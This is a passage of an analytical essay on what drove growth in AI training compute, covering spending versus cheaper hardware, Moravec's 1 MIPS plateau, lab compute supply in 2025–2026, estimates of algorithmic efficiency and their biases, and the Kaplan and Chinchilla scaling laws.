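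We can use these rates to divide a year's growth in compute, about 4.2×, between higher spending and cheaper computation. If spending rose 2.4×, cheaper computation supplied the remaining factor of 1.7, and spending accounts for 61% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. If instead we assume that a dollar bought 1.38 times as much computation each year, spending rose 3.0× and accounts for 77%. The results differ because the price trend covers 32-bit arithmetic and, as Cottier and colleagues note, omits the gains developers made by moving to lower precision. The doubtful prices of Google's chips may also explain some of the gap, since the two calculations would agree if costs had grown 3.0×.

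Epoch AI's breakdown of the growth into physical factors supports the same conclusion. Chip-hours per run grew about 2.6× a year (1.69 × 1.53), close to the growth in cost, which suggests that the cost of a chip-hour stayed roughly constant while chips did about 40% more work per hour each year. So between three-fifths and three-quarters of the growth came from higher spending. Over five years, a constant budget would have bought 5 to 16 times as much compute, while the compute used in frontier runs, growing at 4.17× a year, would increase more than 1,200-fold.

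Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) covers 124 systems from 2009 to 2022 and estimates that cost grew by 0.49 orders of magnitude a year, about 3.1×. For most of these systems, though, Epoch AI calculated the cost by dividing training compute by the price trend for graphics chips, assuming 35% utilisation and a two-year life for the hardware. The resulting cost growth is therefore compute growth with hardware progress taken out. For large-scale systems after 2015, the same report found growth of only 1.6× a year, with a 90% interval of roughly 1.3 to 2.5. AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero flatten that trend, as they do the compute trend. The estimate by Cottier and colleagues deserves more weight than this older series because it starts from chip-hours and the prices of particular chips.

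A training run's cost can be measured as the value the run uses up or as the price of the machines a developer needs to carry it out. For GPT-4, the first figure is $40 million and the second is $800 million. The cost of acquiring the hardware also grew 2.5× a year. It is the more relevant figure for the availability reading, because a developer that could neither buy nor rent $800 million worth of machines could not have trained GPT-4 on OpenAI's schedule.

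None of this shows whether a cheaper run would have produced as good a model, or whether developers had the money before they saw a need for more compute. Cottier and colleagues open by saying that better AI demands exponentially more computing power, and cite scaling laws as evidence. That belief will lead an investor to approve a larger budget.

OpenAI's hardware cost for the whole of development rose from about $4 million for GPT-3 to $90 million for GPT-4, and the number of listed contributors rose from 25 to 284, while the share of the total cost that went to staff barely changed. OpenAI could have expanded both hardware and staff because it had more money or because a larger training run needed a larger team to manage it, so these budgets don't show whether the money or the need came first either.

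### Thirty years at one MIPS

If most of the growth depends on money, then compute should stall when funding does, even while hardware improves. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, thought this had already happened once. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, claimed that computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, while the machines that ran AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS, a million instructions per second. The machines he lists got cheaper instead of faster:

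| Period | Typical machine in AI research | Price | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | IBM 704 | that of a supercomputer | a good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1960s | PDP-1, PDP-6 | a few million dollars | a good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1970s | PDP-10 | not given | just under 1 MIPS |
| early 1980s | VAX | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | about $10,000 | about 1 MIPS |
| 1990 | low-end personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |

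After 1990 the price stopped falling and the power doubled every year, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998. *AI's Sudden Boil*, a chart from Moravec's laboratory pages, shows 1,000 MIPS in 2000, about what ten yearly doublings from 1 MIPS would give.

The 100,000-fold figure is less certain than the plateau. It agrees with the doubling times in Moravec's *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), which says that computing power for a given price doubled every two years until 1980 and every 18 months in the 1980s. That makes 16.7 doublings, or about 100,000-fold growth. But his list of machines implies an improvement of only several thousand times, from a few million dollars for somewhat under 1 MIPS to $1,000 for 1 MIPS. He also puts the supercomputers of 1990 at a billion calculations a second, about a thousand times the speed of the typical AI machine. So AI researchers missed out on growth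 of perhaps a few thousandfold, which is still very large.

At the rate that Sevilla and colleagues found before 2010, the total compute used to train milestone systems rises more than 100,000-fold in 30 years. Moravec's figures, which measure computer speed, stay flat over the same years. Longer runs alone could hardly explain the difference, because on a machine of constant speed, a 100,000-fold increase would turn a run of under half a minute into one of a month. Milestone systems probably also used better machines than most researchers had. Moravec's plateau describes ordinary AI laboratories, and many of their programs did not learn at all.

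Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, asked Moravec whether progress depended on the median researcher's computer or on the best one anybody had. If it depended on the median, dismissing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers would speed up the field. Moravec answered that pooling the equipment of 99% of sites would have given the remaining 1% a hundredfold increase, equal to about seven years of hardware progress, but that the political fallout would probably have cut funding by 90%. Some of the compute that researchers could get was also nearly useless in practice. Moravec described trying to use the Connection Machine, a parallel computer that its makers had placed in a few AI laboratories. In 1992 he never got more than about 40 effective MIPS out of one with 4,096 processors, when the workstation on his desk gave 20.

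In his exchange with Hanson, Moravec said the plateau lasted mainly because of money. Funding fell as AI disappointed its backers, and by the time it recovered, there were more research groups to share it. As computing got cheaper, researchers bought more computers, eventually one for each person, so no single program got more power. A minor reason was that John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, and others did not think more power was necessary, and taught their students the same.

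That second reason is a belief about what machine learning requires, and it had the opposite effect from today's belief. These laboratories kept their runs the same size when compute got cheaper, as a developer with a fixed target does in the previous section's toy model.

Computer chess avoided the plateau. A win brought free advertising, so IBM, Control Data, Cray and others lent their best machines. Moravec estimated that a general-purpose computer would need 3 million MIPS to examine chess positions as fast as Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Oil exploration and intelligence work also had large computers, because the returns were high. In all these fields, the supply of compute depended on money. But chess programs also improved steadily as they searched more positions, as one would expect if better play required more compute.

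Hanson also objected that many researchers had avoided vision and speech because they thought computing limited those fields, and had chosen problems they thought were limited by how much a program knew. Moravec replied that these researchers had been wrong. Progress in vision and speech during the 1990s favours Moravec, but history cannot settle the objection, because programs in those fields were switching from hand-written rules to learning from examples at the same time as compute grew.

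### The speed-up of 2010 and the slowdown of 2018

Growth in training compute accelerated around 2010, from about 1.5× a year to more than 4×. Sevilla and colleagues find a change in slope but no jump, and their result is almost the same whether they date the change to 2010 or 2012. Steady hardware progress cannot explain the faster growth. The speed of graphics chips per dollar doubled only every 2.5 years, or grew 1.3× a year, according to the estimate Epoch AI used for its cost series. The switch to graphics chips may have brought a one-off gain, but after that researchers must have used many more chip-hours.

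Growth in training compute later slowed among frontier models. Epoch AI puts it at 6.9× a year on data from 2010 to mid-2020, and at 4.2× after a break it places in 2018. The break is well supported, since a fit that includes one beat a plain exponential in every resample of the data, but its date and the later growth rate are less certain. The break could have come anywhere from late 2016 to the summer of 2019, and the later rate rises to 4.8× if the fitted line is allowed to jump at the break as well as change slope. Notable models as a whole show no clear slowdown.

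Epoch AI tentatively attributes the pattern to a compute overhang, a period in which developers can get much more compute than their training runs use. In this account, experiments were small compared with the available machines until about 2018. Researchers found that deep learning kept improving with scale and quickly moved to larger groups of chips. Beyond about 10²² FLOP, they needed big dedicated clusters and better hardware, and growth slowed to the pace at which developers could get them.

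If that is right, the readings apply to different periods. Before 2018 the compute was already available, and training runs grew because researchers came to expect that larger ones would be worthwhile. Supply determined the rate of growth only after that. Moravec's plateau would count as an earlier overhang, at least for any laboratory that could have afforded more compute than it used.

Epoch AI says it is not confident in the explanation and lacks the information to identify the cause. The proposed limit also looks low for a large company. About 100 V100 chips at 30% utilisation can complete a run of 10²² FLOP in a month. AlphaGo Zero, which Epoch AI leaves out of the fit, used around 20 times as much compute in 2017. A run of 10²² FLOP may have been a barrier for most research groups, but DeepMind had already passed it.

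### Supply in 2025 and 2026

Estimates of how much computing power each laboratory controls are available for recent years, usually in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts OpenAI's share of the world's working AI compute at 10–15% at the end of 2025. OpenAI had disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, which converts to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by then, but some were not yet installed. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running and OpenAI had 11% of them. If it takes six months, about 12 million were running and OpenAI had 14%.

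Anthropic probably had over a million H100-equivalents, and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute, but much of that served cloud customers and other internal uses, such as systems that recommend videos and advertisements. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* puts Google DeepMind's total at 1 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Together, the five leading developers, including Meta, probably had less than half of the world's AI compute.

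A single laboratory could therefore increase its computing power faster than the world's stock of chips grew by outbidding other users. OpenAI did this, growing its computing power about 4× a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025 by Epoch AI's estimate. Such a difference can last only a few years. If two companies that together hold 20% of the total quadruple their compute every year while the total triples, they hold over 80% after five years. From then on they can grow only as fast as the industry makes chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the computing power of chips sold has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, down from roughly 6× in 2023, after ChatGPT's release.

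Money still accounts for most of the increase. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, and Greg Brockman has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. If spending triples while compute quadruples, spending accounts for about four-fifths of the growth on a logarithmic scale, a little above the range for training runs before 2024. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending has been growing even faster, at 4× a year.

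Supply seems to have become tight. The hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30% in early 2026, even though chips keep getting more cost-effective. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the largest cloud companies would invest nearly $700 billion that year and still not buy enough compute to meet demand, partly because some of the money goes into leases and power contracts for later years. Anthropic agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year for all of one data centre and part of another, almost as much as OpenAI's cloud bill for 2025.

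Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate constraint. Electricity might be one, even though it made up only 2–6% of development costs in the four models that Cottier and colleagues examined in detail. They warn that regulation and logistics could delay power supplies. OpenAI expects to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12, its capacity would grow 2.5× a year, down from 3×.

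An H100-equivalent measures only arithmetic speed, but running a trained model also depends heavily on memory and on communication between chips. When Epoch AI took these into account, it found that the world's capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6× in a year, compared with 2.6× for 8-bit arithmetic. A shortage measured in chips may therefore be milder for some uses than for others.

A laboratory's total compute is also a poor guide to the largest training run it can make. An H100 can perform up to about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second. At 30% utilisation, 1.7 million of them would need about 11 days for a run the size of Grok 4. OpenAI could not have joined all its data centres into one efficient cluster, and its customers would have lost service during the run. But the 11-day figure implies that, by the end of 2025, the size of OpenAI's final runs depended largely on how it divided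 its chips between training, experiments and paying users.

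## How much compute released models needed for the same score

Figures for chips and spending show how much compute developers could get. To find out how much a result needed, researchers compare when released models reached the same score and how much training compute each one used. These studies are observational, because nobody planned the training runs to answer this question. A later model that used less compute may differ from an earlier one in its data, purpose and developer's skill, as well as in its method.

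Researchers either identify the model that reaches a fixed score with the least compute each year, or fit a formula that relates performance to compute and date.

### Following the cheapest model

A researcher chooses a test and a score, then records the training compute of the first model to reach that score. The researcher then adds each later model that reached it with less compute than any earlier model that reached it. The slope of a line through these models over time, with compute on a logarithmic scale, gives the yearly rate at which the compute needed for that score fell.

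In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI measured how much compute was needed to match AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They trained 15 popular open-source designs with few adjustments. By 2019, a network could match AlexNet with 44 times less compute than AlexNet used in 2012. The compute needed halved every 16 months, so efficiency grew about 1.7× a year. Between 2012 and 2018, the compute in OpenAI's series of large training runs rose 300,000-fold.

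The rate at which the required compute fell depends heavily on the chosen score. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) estimated this rate for different levels of accuracy, using a formula fitted to ImageNet results. At 60% accuracy, slightly below AlexNet's level, the compute needed halved every 7.7 months. At 84% it halved every 5.4 months, and at 88%, near the best models of the time, every 0.67 months. Methods did not improve as fast as that last figure implies, which is a factor of about 250,000 a year. The accuracy of older methods levels off near such a high score, so they would need an enormous run to reach it, and any newer method that gets there appears to reduce compute by a huge factor.

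Language models pose a further problem, because they outgrow most tests within a year or two. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* therefore puts models and tests on one scale, using 1,324 scores that 179 models achieved on 38 tests. It fits the formula

score = σ(α · (C − D))

where C is the model's ability, D the difficulty of the test, α a measure of how sharply scores rise with ability, and σ an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%. On this scale the best models gained about 0.55 units a year.

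The paper then sorts the models into ability bands 0.3 units wide and tracks the least training compute used in each. That compute fell by between 2× and 400× a year, with a median of about 10×. Each band contains only 6 to 12 models, and estimates differ widely between neighbouring bands, for example 3× a year for abilities from 0.9 to 1.2 but 400× for 1.2 to 1.5. A single pair of models can badly distort such an estimate. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and reached similar ability with about a fifth of the training compute. If compute fell at that rate every month, it would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, in a year.

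The catch-up estimate from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute also follows the models that used the least compute. Epoch AI's 2026 review of the literature gives its median as 16× a year and its author's overall guess as 20×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×. At one level of ability, the line gave a rate of 30,000× a year. Fast rates are plausible for developers who are catching up, because they can copy published methods and distil an existing model whose training compute is not counted.

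Two features of the method exaggerate progress. As developers release more models each year, the least compute used to pass a given score will tend to fall by chance alone. The method also assumes that the first model to pass used only as much compute as the score required at the time. If it used more, part of the later fall comes from removing the surplus rather than from better techniques. That surplus could be large if growth in compute reflects what developers can spend.

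### Fitting compute and date together

A regression uses every model in the data, not just the record-holders. In its simplest form it reads

ability = k · ln(compute) + g · (years since start) + constant

The gain in ability per unit of ln(compute) is k, and the yearly gain in ability at constant compute is g. A model released a year later can reach the same ability with ln(compute) lower by g/k, so the compute needed for that ability falls by a factor of e^(g/k) a year. Because k is in the denominator of the exponent, a small error in k changes this factor a lot.

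Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a more elaborate version, with separate terms for compute and data, to 124 ImageNet models. They found that the compute needed for the same score halved every nine months (95% confidence interval 4 to 25 months), or fell by about 2.5× a year (1.4× to 10×). They also estimated how much each factor contributed to the improvement between pairs of well-known models. Because their curve bends, compute's share depends on whether one changes compute or the date first, so they averaged over every possible order. They attributed between 25% and 70% of the improvement to better algorithms, and usually between 30% and 50% to compute.

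Anson Ho and colleagues brought the approach to language models in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper. They took the error L with which a model predicts text, its number of parameters N and its training tokens D, and fitted

L = E + A/(q_N · N)^α + B/(q_D · D)^β

where E is again the irreducible error, A, B, α and β are constants, and q_N and q_D measure how well a method uses parameters and data. Both q's grow exponentially with the date. The result is that the compute for a given error fell about 3× a year. With updated data, the 95% interval runs from 1.5× to 64×. People often credit the paper with a total gain of 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, which works out at about 2.5× a year.

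Training compute has risen over time, so it is hard to separate the effects of compute and date with a regression. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* therefore estimates k only among models that one developer trained in the same way. Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families each provide four such models, and the average k is 0.168. Given that slope, the ability of frontier models at constant compute rose by 0.297 units a year. The paper's central estimate is e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6× a year.

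The same collection of scores gives very different rates depending on the choice of k. The Llama 2 family alone has a k of 0.20, which implies 4× a year, while Llama 3.1 has a k of 0.12, which implies 20×. Estimating k from all models with known compute lowers the rate to 2.7×, because the slope then includes some of the progress in methods. An ordinary regression that estimates k and g together gives 20×.

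| Source | What stays fixed | Fall in compute per year | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet | 1.7× | – |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | accuracy on ImageNet | 2.5× | 1.4–10× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | error in predicting text | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, regression | ability across 38 tests | 6× | 1–50× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, cheapest models | ability across 38 tests | 10× (median) | 2–400× |
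| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | general ability | 16× (median) | 2–200× |

### How far to trust the rates

The pre-training estimates that Epoch AI reviewed have uncertainty ranges that together span 1.1× to 300× a year. The review's author, who also worked on the 2024 language-model study, gives a best guess of 10× for all training compute, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×, and says the guess might be different on another day. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores far higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. A simple comparison of the two with other GPT models suggests a lower rate of 2–5× a year.

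A rate of 10× a year would also mean that DeepSeek-V3 uses compute about a million times as efficiently as GPT-2, which was released almost six years earlier. That is hard to believe, because the two designs are fairly similar. The review suggests that better training data accounts for much of the gain. The retraining experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggest that another part may come from growth in compute itself.

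The most serious objection concerns how laboratories choose their compute. The 2024 formula gives every laboratory the same quality of methods on a given date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that methods differ, and that laboratories probably choose the size of a run after seeing how well their methods work. For simplicity he looks only at the amount of data, and writes the true relation as

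ln L = constant − β · ln D − β_year · (years since start) − β · ε

where ε is the part of a laboratory's quality that the researcher cannot see. The rate of progress is β_year/β. If laboratories with better methods also train on more data, the regression credits the data with gains that came from the methods, and the estimated rate of progress is too low. If they use less data, the estimate is too high.

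Whitfill argues that the estimated rate could be too low or too high. The firms with the largest datasets may also be the best at using them. But a firm with better methods than its rivals can use a modest amount of data if it only wants to release the leading model. In his simulations, a true rate of 45% a year appeared as 16.5% when the correlation between hidden quality and data was 0.5, and as 93% when it was −0.5. He warns that the sizes of these errors depend on his assumptions.

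Some evidence suggests that the published rate is too high. Experiments with a fixed method gave a β of about 0.37, while the 2024 study found about 0.04. If 0.37 is right, dividing by 0.04 makes the logarithm of the yearly rate about nine times too large, and the corrected rate would be 3^(1/9), or about 1.13× a year, instead of 3×. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument. The two values of β could differ for many reasons, and Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the size of the models in their data.

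The direction of the bias depends on how developers respond to a better method, and the requirement and availability readings differ on that response. In the earlier section's toy model, a developer with a fixed target responds with a smaller run, so a regression overstates progress. A developer whose model has square-root value responds with a larger run, so the regression understates progress. A developer with a binding budget leaves the run unchanged, and bias then arises only if rich laboratories have better or worse methods than poor ones. Efficiency estimates from released models are therefore not fully independent evidence about why runs grew.

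*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* avoids much of this problem, because methods vary little within a family of models from one developer. The drawback is that its slope depends on 12 models, all from Meta.

Developers also tune models to particular tests, which would make methods look better than they are. To check for this, the same paper compared tests on which leading laboratories publish scores with tests on which they do not. Models appeared 0.12 units more able on the first group, but random splits of the tests often produce differences at least as large. At the paper's average k, 0.12 units corresponds to about a doubling of compute. A one-off factor of two would matter little over several years of progress at 6× a year. However, the comparison cannot detect tuning that affects both groups of tests.

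Post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a finished text predictor to follow instructions or reason through problems, can distort the estimates in either direction. The 2024 study covers only pre-training, so it omits the gains from this stage, which can be large. Epoch AI puts the gain from early reasoning models at roughly 10× on some science and mathematics tests. Studies that use the scores of finished models include these gains, but developers seldom publish how much compute post-training took. If a researcher counts the higher score but not the extra compute, the model looks more efficient than it was.

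More recent work has not narrowed the range much. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds that published rates differ by an order of magnitude. It pools four estimates into a rate of about 2.5× a year, with a range of 1.5× to 7.5×. Its main source measures the compute needed to run a model rather than to train it, so the pooled rate is only loosely comparable with those in the table.

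Even so, the objections cast much more doubt on the size of the rate than on its direction. With Whitfill's correction applied in full, the compute needed for a fixed task still falls by about 12% a year. Hernandez and Brown measured the 44-fold reduction in compute at AlexNet's level on networks they trained themselves, so neither undisclosed compute nor a laboratory's choice of run size can explain it.

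### Both trends in one dataset

Most of these studies measure only how the compute needed for a given performance falls. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) also track the best model of each period, so they can compare the growth in compute at the frontier with the fall in compute needed for a given score behind it. Their data covers 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They correct the scores for guessing, so that random answers earn 0%.

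Their regression explains the log-odds of a model's score, ln(score/(1 − score)), by four things:

log-odds = constant + 0.789 · log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

A tenfold increase in compute adds 0.789, enough to raise a score from 50% to 69%. The period term covers improvements that all developers share, the developer term covers lasting differences between companies, which the paper calls "secret sauce", and the remainder is specific to the individual model. Dividing any of these by 0.789 gives the equivalent increase in compute, as a power of ten. The period term for July 2024 to March 2025 is 0.692 higher than for the first year of the data, so a developer in the first year would have needed 10^(0.692/0.789), or about 7.5, times as much compute for the same score.

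The estimate of this shared gain is already 7.8× for the middle period, October 2023 to June 2024, so on these figures shared methods improved early and then stopped improving for most of a year. The gain also depends on the test, and is 11× on a set of difficult mathematics problems.

Differences between developers and between models are larger. DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently. Among the main developers' models, after adjusting for company and period, a model at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. Compute alone explains 32% of the variation in scores across all models, while compute, period and developer together explain just over half.

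Mertens and colleagues measure the two trends with two pairs of models. The best model in their first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, used 10^23.9 FLOP, and the best in the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, used an estimated 10^27.6, about 5,000 times as much. For the opposite trend, they compare the smallest models from major developers that score at least 15%. The earlier one, Google's Flan-UL2, used 10^23.1 FLOP, and the later one, Nvidia's Minitron 4B, used 10^21.4, a 50-fold fall. When they include small developers, the fall is nearly 8,000-fold.

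| Change in log-odds from | Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |
| Score | 30.2% to 84.6% | 16.6% to 18.0% |

At the frontier, extra compute accounts for more than the whole improvement, because GPT-4.5 was relatively inefficient for its compute. For the small models, better methods made up for a large cut in compute, with shared and company-specific progress contributing about equally.

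The fall in compute was 50-fold or 8,000-fold, depending on which models are compared. Developers had passed the 15% mark by January 2023. If the fall had taken all 26 months from then until the end of the data, the two figures would equal about 6× and 63× a year. Both probably overstate the effect of better methods alone. Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down and distilling a larger model, and the compute count leaves out the larger model's training.

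### What happened to old scores and to new ones

The compute that released models needed to score 15% fell sharply while the largest training runs grew. So the claim that a given task needs ever larger runs is wrong in this dataset, as it is in the others.

The evidence better supports the frontier claim, that each new level needed about as much compute as developers used when they first reached it. Even among models from the same developer and period, those trained with more compute scored higher on average. By the regression, a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4.5's compute and OpenAI's methods of the time would have scored about 71% instead of 84.6%.

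Mertens and colleagues go further and attribute 80–90% of frontier performance to compute. The shares are 77% for Llama 2 70B and 88% for GPT-4.5. These are shares of each model's whole performance, so they depend on the starting point. The published coefficients imply a starting point of around 10¹⁸ FLOP, a tiny model by current standards. Most of the 88% therefore reflects the gain from that tiny model to Llama 2. The table above is a better guide to the improvement from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5, though several of its inputs are uncertain.

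The compute figure for GPT-4.5 comes from an outside website, lifearchitect.ai, whose estimates Mertens and colleagues describe as very uncertain. It is about eight times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, the largest run that Epoch AI knows of. If GPT-4.5 used no more compute than Grok 4, the compute used by top models rose at most 630-fold. The starting point is also low, because GPT-4, which OpenAI released in the same first period, used about 26 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B. These corrections reduce the 5,000-fold figure far more than the role of compute. With Grok 4's compute in place of the GPT-4.5 estimate, scaling still accounts for 2.2 of the 2.5 units.

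The slope matters more. In the same regression on the larger half of the major developers' models, a tenfold increase in compute adds only 0.467 units, compared with 0.789 in the full data. With this slope and the lower compute figure, scaling explains 1.3 units, or about half of the improvement, and the shared gain in efficiency rises from 7.5× to about 50×. This subsample has only 61 models, and errors in the compute figures of closed models would make the slope look flatter than it is. But these models are the nearest to the frontier, and the result agrees with *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, where ability rose by about 0.3 units a year at constant compute and by 0.55 at the frontier.

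As a check, Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the outside estimates. The best model is then DeepSeek V3, which scores 73.2%. They put its training compute at 10^25.8 FLOP, about 80 times that of Llama 2 70B, and again conclude that scaling dominates. But 10^25.8 is what the formula 6 × parameters × tokens gives for all 671 billion of the model's parameters, and only 37 billion of them process any one token. If we count only those 37 billion, training on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly four times as much as Llama 2 70B. At the full-sample slope, scaling would then explain only about a quarter of the improvement between the two models. A proper correction would also change the slope, since other models in the data use only some of their parameters for each token, but this check does not support the 80–90% figure.

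Compute could account for anywhere from a quarter to nearly all of frontier progress, depending on which two models are compared and which slope and compute estimates are used. About half seems the most defensible figure for the period up to early 2025. Compute growth was a major cause of better models under any of these calculations, and better methods and data were probably another.

The pattern may also have changed after the period the dataset covers. Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, which use extra compute when they answer a question. Including them lowers the estimated contribution of scale to frontier progress, though scale remains the largest factor. Almost all later frontier models are reasoning models, and Epoch AI's review says that capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute.

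The frontier claim holds only if a smaller run would fall short even with the best methods of its date, and an average slope cannot establish that. Efficiency varied 41-fold among the major developers' own models, so a good method could beat an ordinary one with a tenth of the compute. GPT-5 and Grok 4, released about a month apart, are a likely case. GPT-5 scored 2.65 on the common scale and Grok 4 scored 2.51, although GPT-5's final run was only a fifth as large. A developer with OpenAI's methods did not need 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the final run to reach Grok 4's level in the summer of 2025. Released models cannot show whether xAI needed that much with its own methods, because xAI has not published a smaller Grok 4 trained in the same way.

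## Experiments that vary compute and method separately

Released models differ in method, data and compute, so it is hard to tell which made a later model better. Researchers who train their own models can change one and hold the others fixed. Some have kept the method and changed the compute, to see how much a larger training run improves the model. Others have trained models with both old and new methods, to see how much compute the new ones save and whether that saving depends on the size of the run.

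### What more compute buys under one method

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained Transformers at OpenAI with anywhere from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters. They measured the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the token that actually comes next, averaged over a text. A loss of 2 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of e⁻², about 14%. For models of the best size for their compute, with enough data, they found

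L(C) = (C_c / C)^0.050

where C_c is a constant that depends on how the text is split into tokens. Doubling the compute lowers the loss by 3.4%. The formula has no floor, so it cannot hold for ever, and Kaplan and colleagues say that the loss must flatten out before it reaches zero. But they saw no sign of flattening at the top of their range.

DeepMind followed with a larger set of experiments, more than 400 models of 70 million to over 16 billion parameters. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted

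L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the penalties for a finite model and for finite training. The fitted constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

Compute is about 6ND, so a developer with a fixed budget has to trade model size against data. At the best split, N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and D as C^(α/(α+β)). Both penalties then shrink at the same rate:

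reducible error ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β)) = C^(−0.154)

To cut the reducible error to a fraction r of its present value therefore takes r^(−6.5) times the compute.

| Cut in reducible error | Compute needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.0× |
| 20% | 4.3× |
| 50% | 91× |
| 90% | about 3 million× |

Frontier training compute has grown 4–5× a year. By this formula, that growth shrinks the gap between the best possible loss and the floor by about a fifth each year. With the compute DeepMind used for Gopher, its largest language model of 2021, the best possible loss is about 1.93, or 0.24 above the floor. Halving that gap would take about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, somewhat more than Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

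One per cent more compute removes about 0.15% of the reducible error, whether the run costs ten thousand dollars or a billion. A developer can therefore put any budget to use, and there is no point on the curve at which a run is large enough. The same formula can be used to calculate the compute required for a given loss, as the requirement reading does, or the best loss achievable on a given budget.

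Hoffmann and colleagues start with the compute budget rather than the result. They mention briefly in their introduction that the budget is often known in advance, from how many chips are available and for how long. Though made in passing, the remark describes practice at one of the largest laboratories.

The formula gives the compute needed to cut reducible error by 20%, but not what customers would pay for that improvement. It therefore can't show whether a developer stopped because it reached the limit of its budget or because it expected no return from spending more.

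### How large runs wasted compute

Kaplan and colleagues also recommended using a tenfold increase in compute to train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much data. Developers broadly followed this advice, increasing parameter counts from 175 billion to 530 billion while still training most large models on about 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion, each by about 3.2 times for a tenfold increase in compute. They used three methods. First, they trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and found the lowest loss at each level of compute. Second, they trained models of different sizes at each of nine fixed compute budgets and found that loss fell and then rose as size increased, with the lowest point marking the best size. Third, they fitted the formula above. The three methods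 gave exponents for model size of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, compared with Kaplan's 0.73.

Part of the disagreement came from the learning rate schedule. The learning rate controls the size of each adjustment to the parameters, and developers usually shrink it towards the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every model, however long it trained. A model measured partway through a long schedule has a higher loss than one whose schedule was planned to end at that point, and this distorted the comparison between model size and data. Many of their models were also very small, with under 100 million parameters.

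DeepMind tested the new rule by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and over four times the data. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, more than 7 points above Gopher, and did better on many other tasks.

The formula also gives an estimate of how much compute the older models wasted. It predicts a loss from each model's size and amount of training data, and inverting it gives the least compute that could have reached that loss.

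| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute (6ND) | Least compute for the same loss | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ | 1.1 × 10²³ | 3.0 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10²³ | 1.3 × 10²³ | 3.9 |
| MT-NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 8.6 × 10²³ | 1.4 × 10²³ | 6.3 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ | 4.9 × 10²³ | 1.2 |

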